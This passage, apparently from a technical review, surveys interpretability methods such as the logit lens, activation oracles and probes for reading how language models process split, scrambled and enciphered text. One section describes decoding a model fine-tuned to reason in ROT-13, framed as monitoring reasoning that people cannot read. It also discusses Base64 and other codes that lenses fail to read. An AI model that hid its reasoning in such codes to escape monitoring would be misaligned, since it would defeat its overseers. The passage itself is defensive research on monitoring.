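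This result is partly built into the design, because the researchers used the same lens to choose which outputs to delete and to check whether the word was still there. A follow-up avoids the problem by measuring the model's answers. Llama2-7B named the capital for 95% of countries when the country's name was one token and for 88% when the name was split in two. Accuracy was 74% with random feed-forward outputs switched off, and 41% with the outputs that decoded to the country's name switched off. The 33-point gap is good evidence that the model uses these outputs, but it doesn't show that they hold only the word's identity, since an output that points towards "France" may also carry facts about France.

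### The recovery score

Kaplan and colleagues mostly split words into a few fragments and decoded them one at a time. Yang and colleagues wanted a measure for whole questions spelled out in single characters. Their example is "What is natural gas?", which has five canonical tokens ("What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?"). Split into characters, it has 20 tokens, including the three spaces.

At a given layer, the researchers decode the hidden state at every character and keep the *K* best matches, normally five. Call the collection of all these matches $P^{(\ell)}$, and call the set of distinct canonical tokens $T$. The recovery score is the share of $T$ that appears anywhere in $P^{(\ell)}$:

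$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}.$$

For the example question, five matches at each of 20 positions give at most 100 candidates. Suppose the candidates include "What", "is", "gas" and "?" but not "natural". Four of the five targets are present, so the score is 80%. A word that occurs twice in the text counts once.

This test is much more lenient than that of Kaplan and colleagues, who accepted only the best match at the last fragment of the word itself. A recovery score of 80% is therefore not equivalent to a retrieval rate of 80%.

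Yang and colleagues measured the score in every layer of three instruction-tuned models on four question-answering benchmarks. They decoded with the output matrix in their March 2026 preprint and with the input matrix in the current version. The table shows both sets of scores on ARC-Easy's school science questions at each model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy, canonical | Change with character-level input | Best recovery, output matrix | Best recovery, input matrix |
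|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 75.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 72.2% | 69.9% |

Gemma 2's score could not change with the lens because the model has only one vocabulary matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output matrices, and its score fell by 21 points when the lens used the input matrix. Much of what counted as recovery with Qwen's output matrix apparently did not resemble the current word when compared with the input vectors.

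The curves over the layers differ between models but hardly between benchmarks. In Gemma, the score rises within the first few layers and stays high to the end. In Qwen and Llama, decoding with the output matrix recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in the early layers, but the score rises sharply in the middle and late layers. The late rise is ambiguous because the output matrix decodes predictions best in the late layers. If a late layer predicts "gas" at the space after "natural", "gas" counts as recovered before the model has read any of its letters.

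As a check, Yang and colleagues counted a token only if it was decodable at one of its own characters, so "gas" had to appear at "g", "a" or "s". Scores dropped only slightly, which suggests that most recovered words do appear at their own letters. The order of the models stayed the same, and Llama still showed two stages. They also varied *K* from 1 to 20. Larger values necessarily raised the scores, but the layers where recovery began and levelled off barely changed, so the pattern does not depend on low-ranked matches.

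### Recovery and robustness

If word recovery explains robustness, as Yang and colleagues hold, models that recover more words should lose less accuracy.

This holds within a family of models. Larger Qwen models recovered more than smaller ones, and the larger Gemma model had much stronger recovery in early layers and was more robust. But larger models are better at most things, so comparing sizes can't show that better recovery causes the greater robustness.

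Token recovery does not predict how many points a model loses across model families. With the input matrix, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% of the ARC-Easy tokens and lost 35.8 points, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% and lost 2.3. With the output matrix, the two models' recovery scores were within three points of each other on all four benchmarks, yet Llama still lost between 22 and 34 points more than Qwen. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 lost 58.4 points, although its recovery curve was much like Qwen's.

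The researchers acknowledge that models with similar recovery can differ widely in robustness, and they found no architectural reason for this. Neither sharing one matrix between input and output nor using sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, accounts for the pattern.

These figures could still be consistent with the view that recovery matters. First, later layers can only use a word if it is recovered before they run, and the best score over all layers doesn't show when that happens. In Yang and colleagues' removal experiments, deleting recovered words did the most damage in early layers, which supports this explanation. Second, some tokens matter more than others. A model that recovers "What", "is" and "the" but misses "photosynthesis" may score 75% and still have no chance of answering the question.

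Recovering the words may also be only one of several things a model needs to do. Mistral may recover them and then fail at a later step, for instance because a prompt full of single letters makes it worse at following the instructions. The recovery score would not reflect this failure.

At Qwen's best layer, the lens fails to recover almost half of the tokens, yet Qwen's answers hardly suffer. Some of the missing tokens may appear in other layers, as with the split words in Llama 2, where the lens recovered just over 80% at the best layer and 93.2% across all layers. Others may be unnecessary for answering a multiple-choice question. Qwen may also represent these words in a form that doesn't resemble their input vectors, in which case the low score would mostly reflect the lens's limitations.

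### Words that decode without being assembled

A high score can also mislead, because a word may be decodable for reasons other than the joining of its letters.

The simplest case is a canonical token that is only one character long. The question mark in "What is natural gas?" is the same token in both versions of the text. Before the first layer runs, the hidden state at that position is the embedding of "?", so the input-embedding lens will normally return "?". The example question therefore starts with a score of 20%. Punctuation, the word "a" and option labels such as "B" raise the score of a benchmark prompt in the same way. Subtracting the score at layer 0, or leaving such tokens out of $T$, would remove this effect.

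Some words will appear among the decoded candidates for almost any text because, as Belrose and colleagues found, the logit lens favors certain tokens. A prompt of 200 characters yields up to 1,000 candidates per layer, so if "the" is a favored token, it will eventually count as recovered. Searching only at the positions of a word's own letters makes such false matches much less likely, since the six letters of "France" give at most 30 candidates. As a further safeguard, researchers can count how often the same procedure finds plausible words that are not in the text, such as "Germany".

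Context is harder to exclude. By the time the model reaches the "F" in "What is the capital of F", a handful of countries are likely, and "France" may be among the five best matches at that letter. This would count as recovery under the check on a word's own letters, even though the model hasn't yet seen "rance". A stricter test would require the word to appear at its last letter, as Kaplan and colleagues did with fragments. Their test without context is the best evidence that models assemble words, but it used words split into a few pieces, and assembling a word from ten single letters may be a different task.

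Repetition works in a similar way. A science question often shares words with its answer options, so "gas" may appear in both the question and option C. At the second occurrence, the model can attend to the first and copy information from it. If the model assembled the word correctly the first time, every later occurrence would then be decodable. To avoid this, an experimenter can score only the first occurrence of each word.

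Word recovery is still plausible, because context and copying can't explain why isolated fragments decode to the right word, or why the probability of "Paris" drops sharply when the letters of "France" can't attend to one another. But context and copying inflate the recovery score by an unknown amount, which may vary between models. This is another reason not to read much into the 16-point difference between Llama and Qwen.

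### What a failed decoding means

When a lens does not return the word, the model may have failed to identify it, or the lens may have failed to decode it. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) notes that a low logit lens score doesn't necessarily mean that the correct answer can't be decoded from that layer.

A lens tests whether a hidden state points in one direction. The word could be present along another direction, which a trained probe might find. It could also be spread over several positions, or the model might store it at the following space rather than at the last letter. A strict comparison may also reject a hidden state that identifies the right word, because vocabularies often contain separate tokens for "gas" with and without a space before it, and for "Gas".

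Hidden states are particularly hard to decode in early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated, and it treats the results as evidence of what is decodable, not of what causes the output. Studies of split words can't skip the earlier layers, because models assemble these words in early and middle layers. The input matrix suits early layers better, because the hidden state starts as an input vector, but it too becomes less suitable as the layers add other information.

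Patchscopes fails on 22.6% of multi-token words, but a missing entry in the model's inner lexicon is only one possible explanation. The model might have an entry for the word but be unable to decode its own middle-layer vector when that vector is inserted at the input. The prompt also matters. When Kaplan and colleagues extended the vocabulary, they used a different prompt that only repeated the inserted vector four times. A word is much more likely to be missing from the lexicon if decoding fails with two or three prompts and the model also gives wrong answers when the word is used normally.

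### Newer decoders

Researchers have since built decoders that address some of these weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer they measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the final hidden state at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, which they insert into the logit lens:

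$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Decoding a hidden state produces a list of tokens that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The list can reveal concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. The method is poorly suited to split words, because its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers and its basic version can only output single tokens.

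Other decoders answer in free text, so they can name words of any length. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. To query one, a researcher puts the hidden states into placeholder positions in a prompt and adds a question in plain English (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). For example, one could insert the hidden states for the six letters of F-r-a-n-c-e and ask which word the letters spell.

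In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

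However, a fluent decoder can fill gaps with plausible inventions. Given text about Korean historical records, the system of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. They found that its descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details. Learning whether a model has read "France" requires the detail, because a description such as "a question about a European capital" would fit Germany just as well. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists the decoder's own language habits and a poor fit between decoder and hidden state among the likely sources of such inventions.

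An activation oracle's failures are no easier to interpret than those of a simple lens. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in a hidden state from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle trained on ordinary text might have a blind spot for text written in single letters.

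One advantage of studying split words with these tools is that the experimenter knows the right answer and can list the alternatives. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating how far to trust an oracle, using models that had learned a secret word but never said it. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. Having it score each word in a list of candidates gave the highest accuracy with all four oracles, and the scores separated right from wrong answers better than any other method. For F-r-a-n-c-e, the list could include France, Germany and other countries that fit the sentence, and lookalikes such as "Frances" and "finance". If the oracle scored "France" higher than the other countries, it would have used the letters as well as the context.

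## Decoding enciphered text

Enciphering changes the letters themselves, so the model cannot recover a word just by joining them. If a lens still returns the English word at a middle layer, the model has connected the code with English before that layer. It may be decoding a word it has read or encoding one it is about to write.

### Three possible readouts

In ROT-13, "The capital is Albany" becomes "Gur pncvgny vf Nyonal". If a model writing the coded sentence has just finished "pncvgny", the logit lens could return any of three words at that position.

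| Readout | What it would represent |
|---|---|
| capital | English for the coded word just written |
| is | English for the next word, before the model enciphers it |
| vf | The next word in code |

The readout "vf" is the least informative, because a model writing coded text must arrive at the coded token by the last layer anyway. The other two are easy to tell apart at the end of a word but not in the middle, because a model reads back every token it writes. After "pncv", it has read half of "capital" and must still write the other half, so the readout "capital" could be a translation of the input or a plan for the output.

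### Reasoning written in ROT-13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether a lens could read a model's reasoning when people can't. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to reason in ROT-13 and answer in English. They then asked it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer that one, the model had to identify Sally Ride and her home state, California. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Because ROT-13 is easy to reverse, the researchers could compare the lens's output with a true English transcript of the reasoning.

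When the model was about to complete each coded word, the researchers measured the probability that the lens gave to the word's English translation. On average, this probability was low at layer 40 and peaked around layer 58 of 80. For a question about the US president in 1905, the layer 40 readout starts with fragments such as "autiful", "Molly" and "ahoma". After the researchers removed low-scoring tokens, the layer 58 readout includes "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born".

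The hidden states at layer 40 may still have held the content that the lens read poorly there. Fang and Marks also built a vector for each person and state by giving the model the name in plain English, recording the hidden state at the name's last token, and subtracting hidden states for random words. During the coded reasoning, the hidden states resembled a concept's vector most closely where the text mentioned that concept. The contrast with unrelated concepts was greatest around layer 20, nearly 40 layers before the layer where the lens worked best.

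To reconstruct whole transcripts automatically, the researchers took the lens's top token at each position and dropped repeated words. They presented the result to a small model, Llama-8B, as corrupted text and asked it to restore the original. A larger model, Llama-70B, then rated from 0 to 10 how closely the restored text matched the true transcript. Text restored from layer 58 received much higher ratings than text from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 helped little, but keeping only the tokens that scored above a threshold at layer 58 clearly improved the ratings.

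This pipeline doesn't use the cipher's key, but the researchers picked layer 58 by comparing readouts with the true translations. Someone without the key would have to choose a layer another way, perhaps by picking the one whose output reads most like English.

The restoring step also introduces errors. In one transcript, the coded reasoning correctly named Hillary Clinton as Secretary of State in 2009. The lens returned "Cond" several times, and the filtered readout contained "200" without the final 9. Llama-8B wrote that Condoleezza Rice, Clinton's predecessor, held the office in 2009, although it named Clinton later. In the transcript about Sally Ride, it added a birth year and changed her birthplace to Sacramento, but neither detail was in the coded reasoning. Anyone monitoring a model this way should check names and dates against the raw lens output.

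ROT-13 is also a favorable case. The training examples were the original model's English reasoning with each letter replaced, and the fine-tuning left both vocabulary matrices unchanged, so the easiest solution may have been to keep the English processing and add an enciphering step near the end. Fang and Marks warn that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly. Barez and colleagues cite a more general doubt about whether every meaningful computation in a model can be faithfully described in human language. If some cannot, a vocabulary lens would still return tokens for them, and those tokens could mislead.

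### Translation or plan

At least some of the English in these middle layers was not a translation of anything the model had read. In the reasoning about the president of 1905, Albany first appears in a sentence that says it is the capital of New York. The lens returned "Albany" at layer 60 while the model was still writing "New York" in code. The question hadn't named the city either, so there was no earlier "Albany" to translate. This is only one passage, however, and both explanations fit most readouts.

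A better-designed prompt can separate the two. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on ten ciphers. In their reverse-dictionary task, the prompt defines a word in plain English and asks for it in code. The prompt contains the word in neither English nor code, so an English readout of the word can't be a translation from the prompt.

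The lens showed the English word in earlier layers than its coded form. When Gemma 2 answered in Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits, the lens showed the English word at layer 33 and the coded form at layer 40. The other two models behaved similarly. When Llama 3.1 8B had to convert "water" to "w4t3r", the lens showed the whole word around layers 22 to 24 and shorter pieces from layer 28. The coded characters appeared only in layers 31 and 32. *The Latin Substrate* describes a similar late stage for scripts, with romanized fragments legible in the last ten layers.

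These results are consistent with a model planning in English and enciphering at the end, but they rest on few examples. Gross and colleagues examined only prompts that a model had answered correctly, which left five of the 30 ROT-13 prompts for Qwen3 and none for Llama or Gemma. They also describe the dictionary task inconsistently, since a later passage says the model translates a coded word into English. It is therefore unclear which prompts some of the readouts came from.

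Even an unambiguous readout can't show that later layers use the English word. An intervention can, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a suitable one. The researcher measures how far a hidden state points along the vectors for two words, exchanges the two values and leaves everything else unchanged. The outcome depends on where the researcher makes the exchange:

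- To test for a translation of the input, use the prompt "What is the capital of Senapr?" and exchange "France" for "Italy" at the last fragment of "Senapr". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, later processing uses the decoded word.
- To test for a plan, exchange "Albany" for "Boston" just before the model starts to write "Nyonal". If it writes "Obfgba", which is Boston in ROT-13, later layers encipher the English word. The exchange has to come before the first fragment, because by then no part of the coded word exists to be translated.

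If swapping out the English word changes nothing, the word may have been a by-product, or the swap may have come too late or missed other copies of the word. Neither Fang and Marks nor Gross and colleagues ran this test.

The closest existing experiment concerns single letters. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) first studied how Gemma-2-9B continues a list of sums in which every answer is one too high (1+1=3, 2+2=5). Six attention heads were necessary for this. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run on ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero and the model gave the ordinary answer every time.

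They then used the same six heads to test a shift cipher that the model had to infer from examples such as c → e and x → z. This time they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run in which each letter mapped to itself. The model then gave the correct shifted letter much less often and returned the original letter more often. This suggests that the model has the unshifted letter available and that these heads, which are in the second half of the network, help apply the shift. They can't be the whole mechanism, because the model still gave some shifted answers. The prompt also shows the letter to be enciphered, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model plans a whole English word.

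### Substitutions defined only in the prompt

A shift cipher follows alphabetical order, and a model may have seen many examples of it in training. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by replacing whole tokens with arbitrary tokens of similar frequency. The prompt contains worked examples in the altered text but no key.

In the reversible condition, a token always had the same substitute, so "school" became "apple" every time. In the irreversible condition, the researchers drew a new random substitute for each occurrence, which left nothing to decipher. A model can often guess the answer from the unaltered words, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of deciphering. But because both conditions altered the same tokens, any advantage in the reversible condition must come from the consistent substitutions. The table gives that advantage in percentage points for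 prompts with 20 examples.

| Task (share of vocabulary altered) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, review sentiment (50%) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon, review sentiment (60%) | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion (30%) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Winogrande, pronoun resolution (10%) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

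With 50 examples, Llama's advantage on the Amazon reviews grew to 10.1 points (82.6% versus 72.5%). A 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate in both conditions, but the gap between them was about the same.

The gap shows that models learn something from consistent substitutions, but they don't have to recover the original words to do so. If "love" always becomes "today", then "today" will appear mostly in positive reviews, and a model can learn that association from the examples without connecting "today" with "love". The researchers also favored examples that contained the altered words of the test question, which would make such associations easier to learn. The gap nearly disappeared on Winogrande, where a single word rarely indicates the answer. That fits this explanation, but so few tokens were altered there that the gap would probably have been small anyway.

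Fang and colleagues looked for further evidence inside Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 30 common words from the Amazon reviews and gave each a fixed substitute. They then applied the logit lens at the position just before each altered word and compared the ranks of the original and the substitute:

$$\text{rank difference} = \text{rank}(\text{original}) - \text{rank}(\text{substitute}).$$

Rank 1 is the highest, so a positive difference means that the lens ranks the substitute higher. In the deeper layers, the difference moved from negative to positive as the model processed more occurrences of a word. The irreversible condition showed no such trend. The researchers interpret these results as the model beginning to understand the cipher.

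Here the lens showed the model's prediction one position before the altered word. A preference for "today" over "love" means that the model predicts the coded text, not that it has decoded it. Evidence of decoding would be the opposite result, with "love" among the top tokens at or after the position of "today". Repetition might also explain the trend, because a fixed substitute occurs repeatedly in the reversible prompt, whereas the random substitutes came from a pool of 570 words and each occurred much less often. A fairer control would use the same 30 substitutes equally often but place them at random. The researchers also tried Patchscopes but found nothing with it.

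### A network trained on cryptograms

Decipherment is easier to see in a network that does nothing else. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters on cryptograms, puzzles in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. The network is given only the coded text and must work out which of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys produced it. Unlike the language models above, it can attend to later as well as earlier positions.

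ALICE got about 1% of characters wrong on texts shorter than 128 characters. It also solved ciphers it had not seen in training, provided it was trained on about 1,500 different keys. When trained on 1,000 keys, it fitted the training examples but did much worse on new ciphers. Memorized keys would not help with a new cipher, so success on new ciphers reflects a general procedure.

Shen and Smith examined the layers in two ways. The first, early exit, applies the network's own final decoding steps after an earlier layer, as the logit lens does. The error rate of these early outputs fell from layer to layer. For the second, they trained a separate probe on each layer to output the plaintext, then counted the sequences of one to eight characters in the probe's output and in the true text. The counts of single letters already matched well in the early layers, but the counts of longer sequences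 matched only in later ones. Shen and Smith compare this with how people solve cryptograms, by starting with letter frequencies and then looking for words.

The result for the early layers is weaker than it looks because letter counts ignore order, so "listen" and "silent" have the same counts. A probe could score well by producing letters at their usual English frequencies, even if the layer had not yet determined which symbol stands for "e". The falling error rate is better evidence of gradual decipherment because it compares the texts position by position. Shen and Smith did not alter the early layers, so it is unclear whether the later layers depend on frequency information.

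Plaintext in ALICE's middle layers is also easier to explain than English in the middle layers of a language model. ALICE's only task is to output the plaintext, so a translation of the input is the same thing as a plan for the output.

### Base64 and unfamiliar codes

Base64, a common way of representing data as plain characters, is harder to read letter by letter than any substitution cipher. It turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so a word's encoding depends on where the word starts. On its own, "cat" becomes "Y2F0", but with a space in front it becomes "IGNhdA==". Even so, chatbots could answer questions written in Base64 by 2024. *LLMs Understand Base64* gives the example "V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=", which encodes "What is 2 + 3?".

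Interpretability research on Base64 has mostly shown that models recognize the format. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) found a direction for Base64 text in the activations of a one-layer model, and activating it made the model write Base64. The direction represents the format but doesn't reveal what the text encodes. Gross and colleagues looked for the encoded content by applying the logit lens to Gemma 2 as it wrote words in Base64. They didn't find the English word or pieces of it in any layer, only the first two Base64 characters. Gemma may have memorized the codes of common words, or it may represent the English in a form the lens doesn't detect.

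Gross and colleagues also tried to isolate individual ciphers by computing a vector from the difference between coded and plain text and adding it to Llama's hidden states. The ROT-13 vector often made Llama 3.1 8B answer in other languages, including Welsh, Swahili and Somali, so it probably captured a general departure from English. Vectors for shifts of 7 and 21 often produced ROT-13 instead, the more familiar cipher. Such vectors are therefore unreliable for studying rare codes.

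No published study appears to have intervened on a large language model's hidden states to trace how it decodes Base64 or a code absent from its training data. The substitutions used by Fang and colleagues come closest to a new code, but their only evidence from inside the model is lens readouts.

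## Similarity scores and trained probes

A model may represent a word such as "relationship" in a direction that vocabulary lenses can't detect. Researchers can look for such a representation by measuring how similar the altered word's hidden state is to the normal word's, or by training a probe, which learns from examples which directions carry the information.

### Scrambled words

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, compared hidden states to study words with scrambled middles, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship". People can usually read these as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The original words were all single tokens, while the scrambled versions usually become several fragments. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers took the hidden state of the original token, $u_\ell$, and that of the scrambled word's last fragment, $v_\ell$. Their semantic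 reconstruction score, or SemRecScore, is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$\mathrm{SemRecScore}_\ell = \frac{u_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{|u_\ell|\,|v_\ell|}.$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Canonicity uses the same formula on split words in late layers.

The experiment varied the scramble ratio, which is the share of a word's inner letters that the researchers shuffled, and context integrity, which is the share of the surrounding words that they left in place. They replaced the other surrounding words with underscores. Each variable had five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), giving 25 conditions. Of 20,000 samples from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, 7,556 met the requirements, which included a target word of at least ten letters. The models were instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

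At layer 0, the scrambled word's vector was unrelated to the original's, even when the scrambling was light. Similarity then rose through the layers to a final value that depended heavily on the scramble ratio. Words with a quarter of their inner letters shuffled came close to 1, but fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5.

Context made hardly any difference. The curves for the five context levels nearly coincided, with a slight drop when the researchers removed all context. The 3-billion-parameter model did not rely more on context even when the words were fully scrambled. Wei and colleagues conclude that word form matters far more than context, and they contrast this with human readers, who rely on context when they can't recognize a word from its form.

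The design probably understates the role of context. A hidden state can't draw on later words, so removing the words after the target could not have affected the score. The original word apparently had the same context removed as the scrambled one, so the loss would change both hidden states and could leave them just as similar. Long words are also the easiest to recover from form alone, because few of them share the same letters. When "form" is scrambled into "from", the model can recover the original word only from context.

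In the two smaller models, similarity kept rising through the last layer, but in the largest, with 70 billion parameters, heavily scrambled words became less similar to their originals again in the later layers. The researchers suggest that large models reinterpret such words as unrelated ones. The late layers may instead be preparing to predict the next token, and the large model may predict a different continuation after a badly garbled word. Cosine similarity can't distinguish between these explanations, but a probe trained to detect the original word in those layers might.

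### What cosine similarity measures

Two hidden states can be similar for reasons that have little to do with word meaning. They may share a context, and in the last layer they mostly determine the next token. A last-layer similarity score near 1 may therefore show only that the model predicts the same continuation after both words.

Hidden states from different texts can also be quite similar. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) compares the hidden states of different prompts at the last token of the user's turn in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The angle between them averaged 34.6°, a cosine of about 0.82. This shows that zero is the wrong reference point, although a figure from one model and one special position isn't a baseline for scrambled words. Wei and colleagues do not report scores for unrelated words in the same sentence, so a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret.

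Cosines near 1 also make differences look small. Two vectors of length $R$ at an angle $\theta$ are $2R\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. At a cosine of 0.95, this distance is 32% of their length. Increasing the angle from 10° to 30° roughly triples the distance but lowers the cosine only from 0.985 to 0.866, which is why David and colleagues report angles.

They also measured the effect of ordinary typos by replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. In three models from different families, this turned the hidden state at the changed token by 43° to 56° (a cosine of 0.73 to 0.56), with no consistent trend across layers. This may not conflict with the steady rise that Wei and colleagues saw, because the changed token is not necessarily the last one in its word, so the model may not yet have read the rest of the word. The effect on later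 positions fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

To validate SemRecScore, Wei and colleagues compared it with the model's behavior. For each scrambled word, they measured how far the model's probabilities for continuing the prompt diverged from its probabilities with the original word. They compared pairs of scramble levels for the same word and counted how often the level with the lower final-layer score had the larger divergence. The share of pairs where this held approached 100% as the difference between the two levels approached 1.

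The result at a difference of 1 is true by construction. The only two levels that far apart are 0 and 1, and at level 0 the "scrambled" word is the original, so its similarity is 1 and its divergence is 0. Any change to the word lowers the similarity and raises the divergence. Smaller differences are a real test because only one of the four pairs that differ by 0.25 includes the original. The share also rose sharply there, which is better evidence for the score. However, heavier scrambling could lower the score and change the continuation independently. Comparing different scrambles of one word at the same ratio would avoid this problem. The validation also covers only the final layer, but a model that uses the recovered word must have it in an earlier layer.

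### Attention to the fragments

Wei and colleagues also added up the attention from a word's last fragment to all the word's fragments, including the last, over all heads in a layer. This total rose with the scramble ratio in every layer of all three models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it followed the same pattern without any context.

Some of the increase comes from adding up more weights. Each head contributes one weight to the total for an unscrambled word, which is a single token, but several for a scrambled word, which is split into fragments. Heavier scrambling probably produces more fragments, so a fairer comparison would hold their number fixed.

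Certain heads stood out at every level of scrambling. In the smallest model, these were heads 2 and 3 in the lowest layer and heads 14, 24 and 25 in the last. More heads joined them as scrambling increased. Wei and colleagues call them form-sensitive heads and infer that they specialize in processing word form. But many heads might attend to nearby tokens whatever those tokens are, and the researchers did not switch off any of the form-sensitive heads to test whether the model needs them. The comparison with neighboring words that Kaplan and colleagues made in normal text would be a useful control.

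### Controls for probes

To fit a probe for word identity, a researcher collects hidden states from many scrambled words, trains a classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The classifier may learn to do the task itself and so produce an answer that the model never computed.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Its accuracy on new examples should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a stricter control for probes that read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. Such a probe might recognize each word and memorize its usual tag. To measure how easily it could do this, they gave each word the same random tag wherever it occurred and trained the probe on these tags.

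A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe is much less able to memorize, so its accuracy is better evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Selectivity also changed their comparison of ELMo's layers, because the second layer was 5.4 points more selective even though the first was slightly more accurate.

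*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. A probe must identify a word from the hidden state before it can look up the word's random tag, so accuracy also depends on the quality of the representation. This is a problem for research on split words, because a model that fully recovers "France" from its letters makes the control task easier, which lowers the probe's selectivity.

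A good control rules out shortcuts in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. For the control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The real probes beat this control by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for split words could shuffle labels among words with the same number of fragments.

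### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor $F$ is the score that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, without using the model's hidden states. The ceiling $C$ is the best score possible from the full input. For a probe score $S$, the share of the available room that the probe recovers is

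$$U = \frac{S - F}{C - F}.$$

For example, earlier researchers had used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained a classifier only on short word sequences from the conversations, and it scored 0.92 to 0.98. If such a classifier scores 0.95 and a probe scores 0.96, the probe closes only 20% of the gap to a perfect score. The model may still represent these attributes, but the probe scores aren't evidence that it does, because the wording of the role-played conversations already reveals them.

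A score can fall below the floor. One published linear probe, applied to a network trained on Othello move sequences, identified whether squares were black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. Garg's floor, which tracks who placed each disc but ignores captures, reached 80%. A linear probe that labeled discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The network does represent the effect of captures, but relative to the player whose turn it is.

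For scrambled words, baseline accuracy may be so high that a probe for word identity is nearly useless. Few English words of ten or more letters share a first letter, last letter and set of inner letters, so a lookup table could identify most of them without a model. A probe that outputs "relationship" may only be detecting which letters are present. A better target is a property that the letters don't reveal, such as whether the word names an animal, with the probe tested on words outside its training data.

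The ceiling matters because damaged text can lose information. The typo "frm" could stand for "farm", "firm", "form" or "from", and no model can always tell which. Garg shows this effect with small transformers that estimate an overall result from several noisy studies. When the data became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered a similar share of what was recoverable (82%, up from 78%), so its lower score doesn't show that the representation deteriorated.

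The ceiling is usually unknown for real language models, and Garg sets it to 1 in most of these cases. The floor depends on the text classifier, so a weak classifier makes the probe look better.

### Token erasure

A probe's failure is usually hard to interpret, but it was the main finding of *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each probe used the hidden state at one token to identify that token or one of its neighbors. They then tested the probes on names and on words that the tokenizer normally splits, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

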